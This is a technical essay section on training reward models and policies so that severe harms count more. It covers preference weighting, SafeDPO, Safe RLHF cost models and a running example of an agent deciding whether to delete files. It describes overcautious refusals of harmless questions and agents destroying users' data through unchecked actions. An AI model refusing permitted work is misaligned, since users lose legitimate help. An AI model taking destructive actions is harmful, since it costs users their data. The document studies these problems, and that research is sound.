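The theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise, so noisy labels might offer a way around it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, while comparisons with exactly the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes also reveal how far apart they are. Under that model, if 73% of raters prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B.

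This works only if disagreement follows the value of the items in a known way. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) doubt that developers can rely on this assumption, partly because developers can't check it and partly because different versions of it give different answers. The second problem appears in the model in Lambert's textbook, which gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance of preferring A to B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook defines an item's score as the logarithm of its strength. Either the score or the strength could measure value, and both versions fit the labels equally well. But if 99% of comparisons favour A, then A is worth 4.6 units more than B by score and 99 times as much by strength.

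Zhao and colleagues also strengthen the impossibility result. They treat a trained model as a set of strategies and a rule for choosing one for each request. They prove that, for any such model and any training algorithm, some goal exists for which even unlimited, noiseless comparisons produce an outcome much worse than the best available. The shortfall can be a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This holds when the model can't tell requests apart well enough to choose the ideal strategy for each. A small amount of cardinal feedback, such as flagging especially poor responses, can keep the shortfall below a constant factor.

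### Why developers still use comparisons

Comparisons have a practical advantage over scores because people find them easier to make. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs of items, then converted the numbers into comparisons so they could measure both groups the same way.

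| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was also faster and had lower error in the other three tasks, which were judging ages, advertising taglines and search results. The results suggest that people don't compare items by scoring each one first. The argument that a score contains more information than a comparison, because anyone can turn two scores into a ranking, assumes that they do.

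Comparisons can have less error per answer than scores and still give worse estimates, because each comparison provides so little information. Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons give better estimates when their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores. When they combined answers from five workers to estimate the actual quantities, using comparisons instead of scores roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where comparisons and scores were about equally noisy, scores did slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358.

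Two details limit how far these results apply to harm. Shah and colleagues rescaled each set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as if the workers' employer already knew the full range of the quantity, but for harm that range is unknown. Their theoretical upper bound on the error under the Bradley–Terry model also grows quickly with the range of scores. Doubling the range from 4.6 to 9.2 makes the bound about 10,000 times larger, though the actual error may grow much less.

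Christiano and colleagues found something similar in the robot tasks. People compared clips more consistently than they scored them, and a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. But the researchers also noted that the relative size of rewards mattered for learning these tasks.

### Testing the ranking on the disk task

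A correct ranking can be enough if a safe option is always available. Skalse and colleagues explain that uncertainty about the true reward does no harm if every reward consistent with the data leads to the same best policy. If raters on the disk task always preferred asking first, the agent would learn to ask every time, and nobody would have to specify how much worse it is to destroy data.

This is a good policy in the example because the penalty for asking is only 1 unit. If asking delayed the user's work by half a day, the developer would want the agent to ask only when the risk justified it, and the labels would have to change with q.

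Raters can produce such labels if they judge the decision itself and know both q and the value of the data. The ranking is then right because the raters have already weighed severity against probability. This is hard to do from a list of file names, since the right answer changes at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Judges may also dislike caution that turns out to be unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one that included checking or correcting earlier steps and one that didn't. An AI judge preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Since both answers were correct, the checking had no visible benefit, just as asking about files has none when they turn out to be junk.

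The result is much worse if raters compare finished runs. Suppose the reward model has to score the decision to delete, but the raters have already seen whether valuable data was lost. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context: anything that affects the labels but isn't available to the reward model. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win, not by their average value.

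One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users benefit slightly, but the few who needed the grant lose a great deal.

On the disk task, acting at once wins whenever no valuable data was lost, which happens in a share 1 − q of comparisons. The next table applies this to the tests for size, permanence and rarity, again with a cost of 20 units for restoring from the backup.

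| Data at risk | q | Better choice on average | Share of comparisons won by acting | Margin in favour of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, no backup | 1 in 1,000 | Act | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 units, no backup | 1 in 1,000 | Ask | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 units, with backup | 1 in 1,000 | Act | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 units, no backup | 1 in 100,000 | Act | 99.999% | 11.5 |
| 10,000 units, no backup | 1 in 5,000 | Ask | 99.98% | 8.5 |

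The first three cases produce identical labels, so this way of collecting comparisons fails the tests for size and permanence. The labels change with q, but acting at once remains the preferred option until q reaches 1 in 2, whereas the correct threshold is 1 in 10,000.

The developer could instead let the reward model read the whole trajectory, including the outcome. It can then give a low score to runs that destroy data, and the policy learns from the average score over many runs. Let a be the margin by which a fast, harmless run beats a careful one, and b the margin by which a careful run beats a destructive one. Acting at once has the higher average score whenever q is below:

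a / (a + b)

With the true values, a is 1 and b is 9,999, which gives the correct threshold of 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that the margins come from rater agreement. If 73% of raters prefer the fast run to the careful one, a is 1. If 99.99% prefer the careful run to the destructive one, b is 9.2. The threshold becomes about 1 in 10, so the agent would accept roughly a thousand times too much risk. With the same b, the threshold would return to 1 in 10,000 only if about 50.02% of raters preferred the fast run to the careful one.

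## Adding severity to a single scale

A developer who keeps a single preference scale can still make severe errors count for more. The developer can change how training uses each preference pair, or ask raters questions whose answers show the size of the harm as well as which item is better. Most changes to the training need someone to supply a number for severity, so a developer will often need both changes.

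### Weighting pairs by harm

The simplest change multiplies each pair's loss by a weight w that grows with the harm at stake. With m for the margin:

weighted loss = w × log(1 + e^(−m))

Suppose a reward model misranks both the spelling pair and the deletion pair, each with a margin of −1. The gradient is 0.731 for the spelling pair, which has a weight of 1, and about 7,310 for the deletion pair, which has a weight of 9,999. If the model can't rank both pairs correctly, training will favour the deletion pair.

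Weights don't directly widen the gap between two scores, though. If many raters label the deletion pair and every label has the same weight, the weight cancels out and the best-fitting margin is still log(p / (1 − p)). A reward model that scores whole trajectories would still lead the agent to accept a risk of about 1 in 10 on the disk task.

Weighting works much better when raters compare finished runs but the reward model scores only the decision to act or ask. Without weights, acting at once won 99.9% of these comparisons at a risk of 1 in 1,000, whatever the data was worth. Now weight each comparison by the difference in value between the two runs. A fast, harmless run beats a careful one by 1 unit, and a careful run beats a destructive one by 9,999 units. The best-fitting margin in favour of acting becomes:

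margin = log((1 − q) × 1 / (q × 9,999))

This is zero when q is exactly 1 in 10,000, the correct threshold. The same method gives the right answer in all five cases used earlier to test for size, permanence and rarity:

| Data at risk | q | Better choice on average | Margin for acting, unweighted | Margin for acting, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, no backup | 1 in 1,000 | Act | 6.9 | 2.3 |
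| 10,000 units, no backup | 1 in 1,000 | Ask | 6.9 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 units, with backup | 1 in 1,000 | Act | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 units, no backup | 1 in 100,000 | Act | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 units, no backup | 1 in 5,000 | Ask | 8.5 | −0.7 |

The weighted margins are correct only because someone supplied the true difference in value for every pair, and because accidents appear in the data as often as they really happen.

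### Unequal error costs

The same arithmetic is much older than preference training. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) for which some mistakes cost more than others. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above 2.1%.

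If correct decisions have zero cost, the threshold for taking the precaution is a / (a + b), as in the disk task. Here, a is the cost of a needless precaution and b is the cost of a missed danger.

Standard classifiers treat both mistakes as equally bad, so their threshold is 50%. Elkan proves that a developer can change this threshold by changing the mix of training examples. For a threshold of t, the developer multiplies the number of harmless examples, or their weight, by t / (1 − t). For the disk task this factor is 1/9,999, which has the same effect as giving each accident 9,999 times the weight of a harmless run.

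Elkan proves this but advises against relying on it. He argues that changing the mix of classes has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers. When one class is rare, a popular decision-tree program often simplified its tree until it predicted the common class every time. He recommends estimating probabilities from the data as it stands, then applying the costs when making each decision.

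His evidence concerns much simpler models than today's, so reweighting may work better on language models. The advice about decisions is still attractive for agents because the threshold can change without retraining. Suppose an agent estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that a folder holds valuable data, and the user then explains that everything on the disk is test data worth at most 100 units. The threshold moves to 1 in 100, so the agent can go ahead.

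### Requiring a larger margin

Another approach makes the reward model separate two items by more when raters strongly prefer one of them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, describes a reward-model loss with a required margin k:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(m − k)))

Raters marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and Meta set the required margin, k, according to the rating. Under the ordinary loss, a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' scores brings the loss down to 0.010. If k is 5, the gap has to reach 9.6 for the same result. So a required margin widens the gap between scores, which a weight doesn't do.

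With only four ratings, however, "significantly better" covers both a good answer compared with nonsense and a careful agent compared with one that wipes a database. The margin also helped most with pairs whose responses clearly differed, which were already the easiest to rank. Meta's safety reward model correctly ranked 94.3% of the "significantly better" safety pairs, but only 55.3% of those in the lowest category. Meta later dropped the margin because the improvement shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

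Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, apply the same idea to the policy directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on an estimated reward, based on how much training has changed a response's probability:

estimated reward = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

Amini and colleagues require the preferred response's estimated reward to exceed the other's by an offset:

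offset = α × f(difference between the two responses' scores)

The function f increases with the difference, and α sets the overall strength. If α is 0, the method is ordinary DPO. The scores can come from people or from an automatic measure such as a toxicity classifier.

The offset method was tested on steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, avoiding toxic text and writing summaries. The toxicity test compared models on how toxic their text was and how close they stayed to the starting model. The offset method produced all of the models with the best combinations of the two when training used 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% of them with 10,000 pairs.

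An offset proportional to a catastrophic loss would be unworkable. With β at 0.1, an offset of 9,999 would require training to multiply the odds of the careful response over the destructive one by e^99,990. A developer could use a logarithm for f, but this would shrink the differences that matter. A loss of 99 units would get an offset of 4.6 and a loss of 9,999 units an offset of 9.2, so a loss about a hundred times as large would only double the offset.

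### Putting safety into the order of pairs

Some methods change which item wins. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs labelled for helpfulness and add a label to each response marking it as safe or unsafe. They then apply three rules:

1. If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

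DPO then trains the policy on the new pairs. On the disk task, a labeller might prefer a fast trajectory in which the agent deleted the only copy of a file to a slower one in which it asked first. SafeDPO would reverse that label.

The rules come from setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability, and any safe response is preferred to any unsafe one. Kim and colleagues also add an offset, Δ, to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They prove that Δ doesn't change the best policy, which already rules out unsafe responses. Δ can still speed up training. *BSO* (2026) describes Δ as heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original objective.

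SafeDPO did well at preventing unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 chat examples, then asked five people to label answers to 100 test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, while Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which needs a separate cost model, scored 0.932 and 0.497. Another test includes both dangerous questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the dangerous questions but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. Safe RLHF refused only 3.2% of the harmless questions, but 15.5% of its answers to the dangerous ones were unsafe.

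Swapping the pairs was essential. When Kim and colleagues instead removed every pair whose preferred answer was unsafe, only 26.5% of the trained model's answers to the dangerous questions were safe.

SafeDPO's binary safety labels are a problem for irreversible actions. Trajectories that lose one photograph and trajectories that wipe the whole disk are both labelled unsafe, so SafeDPO discards such pairs and the agent never learns that wiping the disk is worse. An infinite penalty is also too strong for risks that nobody can eliminate. If it applied to destroying data on the disk task, the risk threshold for checking would be zero, and the agent should check even at a risk of one in a billion.

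The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | Information needed | Does it record the size of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted pairs | Reward model, or policy if used with DPO | A weight for each pair | Yes, if the weights do |
| Required margin | Reward model | A strength rating | Roughly, in four steps |
| DPO with an offset | Policy | A score for each response | Yes, but f may compress it |
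| Unequal error costs | A classifier's training data or its threshold | The cost of each kind of mistake | Yes |
| SafeDPO | Policy | A safe or unsafe label for each response | No |

### Comparing gambles

Raters can reveal the size of a harm without naming a number if one of the options involves a risk. On the disk task, ask a rater to choose between an agent that checks first and an agent that acts at once with a stated probability q of destroying the data. Vary q until the rater doesn't mind which agent they get. With L for the size of the loss, the two options then have the same value:

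9 = 10 − q × L

L = 1 / q

A rater who is indifferent at a risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore values the data at 10,000 units, where a unit is the benefit of avoiding the delay. If the rater's business wouldn't survive the loss, they might be indifferent only at a risk of 1 in 50,000, which puts the loss at 50,000 units. The gamble captures this extra caution without a separate adjustment.

Each answer is still an ordinary comparison. A rater who would rather check at a risk of 1 in 1,000 but act at 1 in 100,000 puts the loss between 1,000 and 100,000 units. The developer can next ask about a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the developer starts out knowing only that the loss is between 10 and 1 million units, five such questions narrow it to a range whose upper end is about 1.4 times its lower end.

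The impossibility theorem concerns comparisons between definite responses, so gambles can avoid it, but they have to connect different tasks. A gamble about the disk alone wouldn't help with the two developers who disagreed about files and spelling, because it compares the data only with a short delay. It would be more useful to ask each developer what risk of losing the data they would accept in return for a correctly spelt report. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 in 1 million values the data at a million times the spelling correction.

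The theory behind this is well established. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a language model is a kind of lottery, since it assigns a probability to each possible response. They use a result from decision theory to show that, under their theorem's four conditions, each response can be given a score such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher average score. For future work, they suggest collecting choices between lotteries.

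### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum showed labellers two chat responses at a time and asked them to pick the better one and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments in total and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who habitually named large sums wouldn't dominate the data.

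With w for the payment, the loss for a pair is:

loss = (m − w)²

This loss is zero only when the margin equals the payment, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even if the preferred response is only trivially better. Developers can apply the new loss to a reward model, or to the policy by calculating the margin from DPO's estimated rewards. On the disk task, accurate payments would give margins of 1 and 9,999, which produce the correct threshold of 1 in 10,000.

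Whitfill and Slocum trained one policy on payments and another on ordinary labels, which record only a choice. On new pairs, the first policy predicted the payments with 55.92% less squared error than the second. This suggests that the payments contain information that ordinary labels don't, although a policy trained to predict payments has an obvious advantage on this measure.

In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum tested which method would choose the model that the labeller preferred overall. To make this testable, they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They also trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the full dataset.

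| Measure | Trained on payments | Trained on ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the labeller's preferred model (401 trials) | 90.27% | 83.29% |
| The same, in the 48 trials where the methods disagreed | 91.67% | 33.33% |
| Ranked new pairs correctly | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
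| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the most convincing because they compare each method's choice with what labellers wanted from a whole model. On the full dataset, both methods ranked new pairs little better than chance. Training on payments helped with the more valuable pairs and did worse on style, as hoped, but the differences are modest.

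In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the true value of each answer. Training on these values gave a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than training on simple choices did after more than 14,000. So accurate numerical labels might be worth collecting even if they cost several times as much as simple choices.

These experiments all used chat tasks, and none involved a catastrophe. One high payment, 6.34 units, was for a full answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. One low payment, 0.13 units, was for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". The first is about 49 times the second, whereas the disk task has a ratio of 9,999. The payments were also less spread out than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with fewer extreme values. The experiments therefore support using numbers to set priorities among ordinary mistakes, but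 they don't test whether people can assign a value to a disaster.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Developers can also score helpfulness and safety separately, then merge the scores into one reward before training the policy. For Llama 2, Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's safety tests, only 55% of unsafe responses scored below 0.15. The rest would have earned a reward for helpfulness alone if their prompts had not been marked as risky.

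*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls such mixtures heuristic. It notes that pushing harder for harmlessness can produce more refusals, and that unsafe answers can become more common with a stronger push for helpfulness.

OpenAI tried to soften this conflict in GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions. Earlier training had taught its models either to answer a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead have two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1 and multiply the results:

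reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that follows OpenAI's safety policy scores 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and a borderline or minor violation scores somewhere in between. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal well. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45. A fully safe answer that gives general advice and scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6, so training favours it.

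Yuan and colleagues found that the failures that remained were less serious. Among unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7% of those from the earlier model o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, but in a comparison that changed only the safety training, human reviewers rated 33% fewer answers as clearly unsafe. The new training used different example answers as well as a different reward, so the graded safety score may not explain all of the improvement.

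However, the product cannot fall below 0, so a severe violation scores the same as an answer that is perfectly safe but useless. In the disk task, a fast, harmless run might have a helpfulness of 1, a careful run 0.9, and a run that destroys data a safety score of 0. Acting at once then has an average reward of 1 − q, which is higher than 0.9 whenever q is below 1 in 10, so the agent would accept a thousand times too much risk. To restore the right threshold, the careful run would need a helpfulness score of 0.9999, which few reward models could reliably distinguish from 1.

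OpenAI designed the method for chat, where a grader can usually see the danger in the text of the answer. The floor matters more for an agent whose actions usually turn out well but occasionally destroy something.

### Can people put numbers on disasters?

Gambles require raters to judge tiny probabilities, and few people have any feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Suppose a rater reacts to every small risk as if it were ten times as large. If their data is worth 10,000 units to them, they'll be indifferent at a stated risk of 1 in 100,000, and the developer will conclude that the data is worth 100,000. The agent will then check too often. If a rater underreacts to small risks, the agent will check too rarely, which is more dangerous.

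A tenfold error is still much smaller than the thousandfold error that came from inferring severity from rater agreement. Developers can also avoid asking about tiny probabilities by linking two easier questions. A rater might be indifferent between checking first and a 1 in 100 risk of losing a morning's work, which puts that loss at 100 units. The same rater might be indifferent between losing the morning's work for certain and a 1 in 100 risk of losing the data. Losing the data is then 100 × 100, or 10,000 units, and the rater never had to consider a risk below 1%. However, errors multiply, so if both answers are too high by a factor of two, the estimate is too high by a factor of four.

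Some people may refuse to name any acceptable risk of losing their family photographs. But if they keep the only copy on one laptop, they already accept some risk to avoid the trouble of making a backup. Asking about that choice may get a more useful answer than asking about an abstract gamble.

Stated payments have a different weakness, because people can name large sums when no money changes hands. Whitfill and Slocum didn't charge their labellers, and cite a 2005 review of earlier studies as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are broadly similar. If every labeller exaggerated by a constant factor, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the problem, but it wouldn't help if people exaggerated more about disasters than about spelling.

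Payments may also be too low, because nobody can pay more than they have. A small business owner might offer the same amount to prevent a loss that would close the business and a loss ten times as large. Gambles don't have this ceiling. A labeller earning about $15 an hour, as Whitfill and Slocum's did, also has little basis for pricing a stranger's database. For agents, better sources would be the owner of the data or a record of what similar losses have cost.

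### Large weights on a few examples

Severity weights can make training unstable even when they are perfectly accurate. Suppose a dataset has 3,888 pairs, the number of trajectories in Plaut's collection, and one pair contains an accident with a weight of 9,999 while the rest each have a weight of 1. That pair has 72% of the total weight. By a standard formula, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, the whole dataset is about as informative as 1.9 equally weighted pairs. If the label on the accident is wrong, or the file had an unusual name, the agent may learn the wrong lesson almost entirely from that one pair.

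The squared loss for payments has a similar problem. At a margin of 0, the gradient is 2 for a pair worth 1 unit and 19,998 for a pair worth 9,999. Large offsets can also make a model less helpful. Kim and colleagues found this with SafeDPO at an offset (Δ) of 50, although the model stayed safe with values from 0 to 20.

Capping the weights makes training steadier but increases risk. With a cap of 100, the threshold on the disk task rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A better remedy is to create more accidents in a simulator, where they do no damage. If the developer replaces the single accident with a thousand varied ones, each with a thousandth of the weight, the total weight on accidents stays the same, but the dataset becomes as informative as about 1,860 equally weighted pairs. The developer still needs the real accident rate to set the total weight.

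Elkan's approach avoids the large weights because the model learns only the probability of an accident, and the cost is applied afterwards. It needs good estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to get from a few thousand trajectories. It also gives up the single scale, because harm is measured separately.

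## Training a separate cost model

For language models, the standard example of a separate cost model is Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each training example is one answer to one question, but the same formulas would work for an agent's trajectories.

### Labelling helpfulness and harm separately

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) describes the two-stage labelling scheme. Annotators first check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and financial crime. They label the answer safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness but still be labelled unsafe. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every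 unsafe one.

Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per question, which gives between 3 and 15 pairs to compare. They also had annotators label the first round's answers with the usual single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% of overall comparisons. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels themselves, they approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

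This makes sense, because an annotator who gives one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and two annotators can weigh them differently. The improvement may not be reliable, though. In the larger *BeaverTails* dataset, which also separates the two rankings, annotators agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for Dai and colleagues' overall preference. They agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an answer was safe.

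None of the 14 categories covers an agent that accidentally destroys its own user's files, so an agent developer would have to add one. The scheme also doesn't record severity. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to rate their certainty from 0 to 3, but an annotator can be very certain that a message is slightly rude.

### The cost model and its zero point

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model's loss has two more terms. Suppose annotators ranked answer A as more harmful than answer B. Let C be the cost score, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is:

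loss = log(1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B)))) + log(1 + e^(−s(A) × C(A))) + log(1 + e^(−s(B) × C(B)))

The first term is the usual ranking loss, except that the more harmful answer gets the higher score. The other two are classification terms, which push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. They compare each answer with an imagined one that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling A unsafe is the same as ranking it as more harmful than the imagined answer, and labelling B safe is the same as ranking it as less harmful. Only the imagined answer's cost enters the formula, so nobody has to write the answer itself.

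The cost model therefore has a natural zero, which ordinary preference scores lack. Suppose A destroys the user's data and B asks first. If A scores +2 and B scores −2, the loss is 0.27. Adding 4 to both scores raises the loss to 2.15, because B's score is now on the unsafe side of zero. The same change would not affect the loss of an ordinary reward model.

The trained cost models were better at separating harmful answers from safe ones than at ranking answers by harm. Over the three rounds of training, they put between 84.54% and 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero, but ranked only about three-quarters of pairs correctly.

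The loss that Dai and colleagues print keeps safe answers below zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe, though a real cost model can still misjudge them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the ranking term can push safe answers over this boundary. Its example has two safe answers, one of which annotators always rank as slightly more harmful. With five answers to the question and the safer answer's score fixed at −0.9, the other answer's best-fitting score comes out at about +0.1. But this calculation gives the comparisons twice as much weight as the safety labels. In the printed loss, every comparison includes both answers' safety labels, so comparisons and labels have equal weight and the best-fitting score is −0.45.

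*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The cost model classified only 94 as safe, while human reviewers found at least 714 safe. The paper attributes the difference to the cost model's sensitivity to keywords. For example, one answer told a novelist that a character couldn't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and the cost model gave it a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. An agent's cost model could fail in the same way by penalising every trajectory that contains a delete command, even when there is a backup.

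### Limiting the average cost

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every response: maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of each possible answer to each possible question at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

average cost ≤ −d

A larger d makes the limit on average cost stricter. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. Because it applies to the average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, which weakens the original goal.

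With the Lagrange multiplier λ as the weight on cost, the policy maximises:

(average reward − λ × (average cost + d)) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps the combined weight on reward and cost constant. If λ is 1, each has half the weight. If λ rises to 3, reward has a quarter and cost has three-quarters.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The second update uses a running average of recent costs, with α controlling the speed:

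new λ = λ × e^(α × λ × (average cost + d))

In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the limit is −3 and the running average is −1, the policy is over the limit by 2. The exponent is then 0.08, and λ rises to 1.083. If the average were −5 instead, λ would fall to 0.923. Because λ also appears in the exponent, its percentage changes are smaller when it is low. At λ = 0.5, the same excess raises it by only 4%.

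### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions, which readily gave harmful answers. They put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model to find questions it still answered harmfully.

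On the researchers' own test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators' choices between the original and final models gave the final model an Elo rating 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gaps correspond to preferring the final model about 89% and 80% of the time.

These were strong results for 2023, but they don't isolate the effect of the cost model, because the attacks and the new labels would probably have helped an ordinary reward model too. The percentage of harmful answers also doesn't measure severity, so it would still be 2.45% if the remaining harmful answers were the most dangerous ones.

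Dai and colleagues also ran three narrower comparisons:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| One overall preference and ordinary training, using the first round's answers | Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF |
| Seven fixed weights on cost instead of an adjusting multiplier | Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other; weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF |
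| The output of a plain safety classifier as the cost | Harmlessness improved much less |

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) ran a larger follow-up to the first comparison in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They collected both kinds of label for the same answers and trained three generations of Alpaca models on each kind. Evaluators then compared every trained model with the model it started from. The win rate was higher with separate labels, by 3.1 to 5.9 percentage points for helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points for harmlessness. However, the models with separate labels also had a limit on cost, which may explain part of the difference.

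The classifier result is more doubtful now, because *Certifiable Safe RLHF* used a plain classifier as its cost model and beat Safe RLHF. On 1,172 questions, human evaluators found its answers less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. Better data could account for the improvement, since the classifier was trained on 2,500 hand-labelled examples, including harmless answers that contained alarming words. The method also replaced the adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty. A plain classifier may give the policy poor guidance when all of the policy's answers are still unsafe, because it has little reason to distinguish a bad answer from a terrible one. Together, the experiments suggest that label quality matters more than the choice between a ranking and a classifier.

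### A rude message and a deleted database

The cost model separates harmful from harmless behaviour, but its labels don't record how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose a customer-service agent answers a complaint slightly rudely when it could have been polite, and annotators label the reply unsafe. They give the same label to an agent that deletes the only copy of a company's database when it could have asked before changing it.

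Both pairs now have the same labels, with one response marked safe and the other marked unsafe and more harmful. If the cost model initially scores all four responses 0, the loss is 2.08 for each pair, and the gradients are the same. Annotators never compare the rude reply with the deletion, because they rank only responses to the same request. Even if they did, a ranking wouldn't show how much more harmful one was than the other.

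As with ordinary preference pairs, disagreement between annotators adds a little information. Suppose 90% label the rude reply unsafe and 99.99% label the deletion unsafe. The classification term alone then gives best-fitting costs of 2.2 and 9.2. Suppose also that the true harm is 1 unit for the rude reply and 10,000 for the deletion. The developer can choose a weight that gets one of the two penalties right:

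| | Rude reply | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| True harm | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cost score | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Penalty if the weight is right for the rude reply | 1 | 4.2 |
| Penalty if the weight is right for the database | about 2,400 | 10,000 |

No single weight works for both harms. With the first weight, and no cost for harmless responses, an agent on the disk task would act at once whenever the risk was below about 1 in 4, but it should do so only when the risk is below 1 in 10,000. With the second, the agent would give up the disk task's full value of 10 units to avoid a 1 in 200 chance of being slightly rude.

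A plain classifier makes this worse if it outputs a probability, as in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. The rude reply would score 0.9 and the deletion 0.9999. *Safe RLHF* also discourages extreme scores during training. To make training more stable, its second and third rounds add 0.01 times the square of each score to the loss, so a score of 10,000 would add a million.

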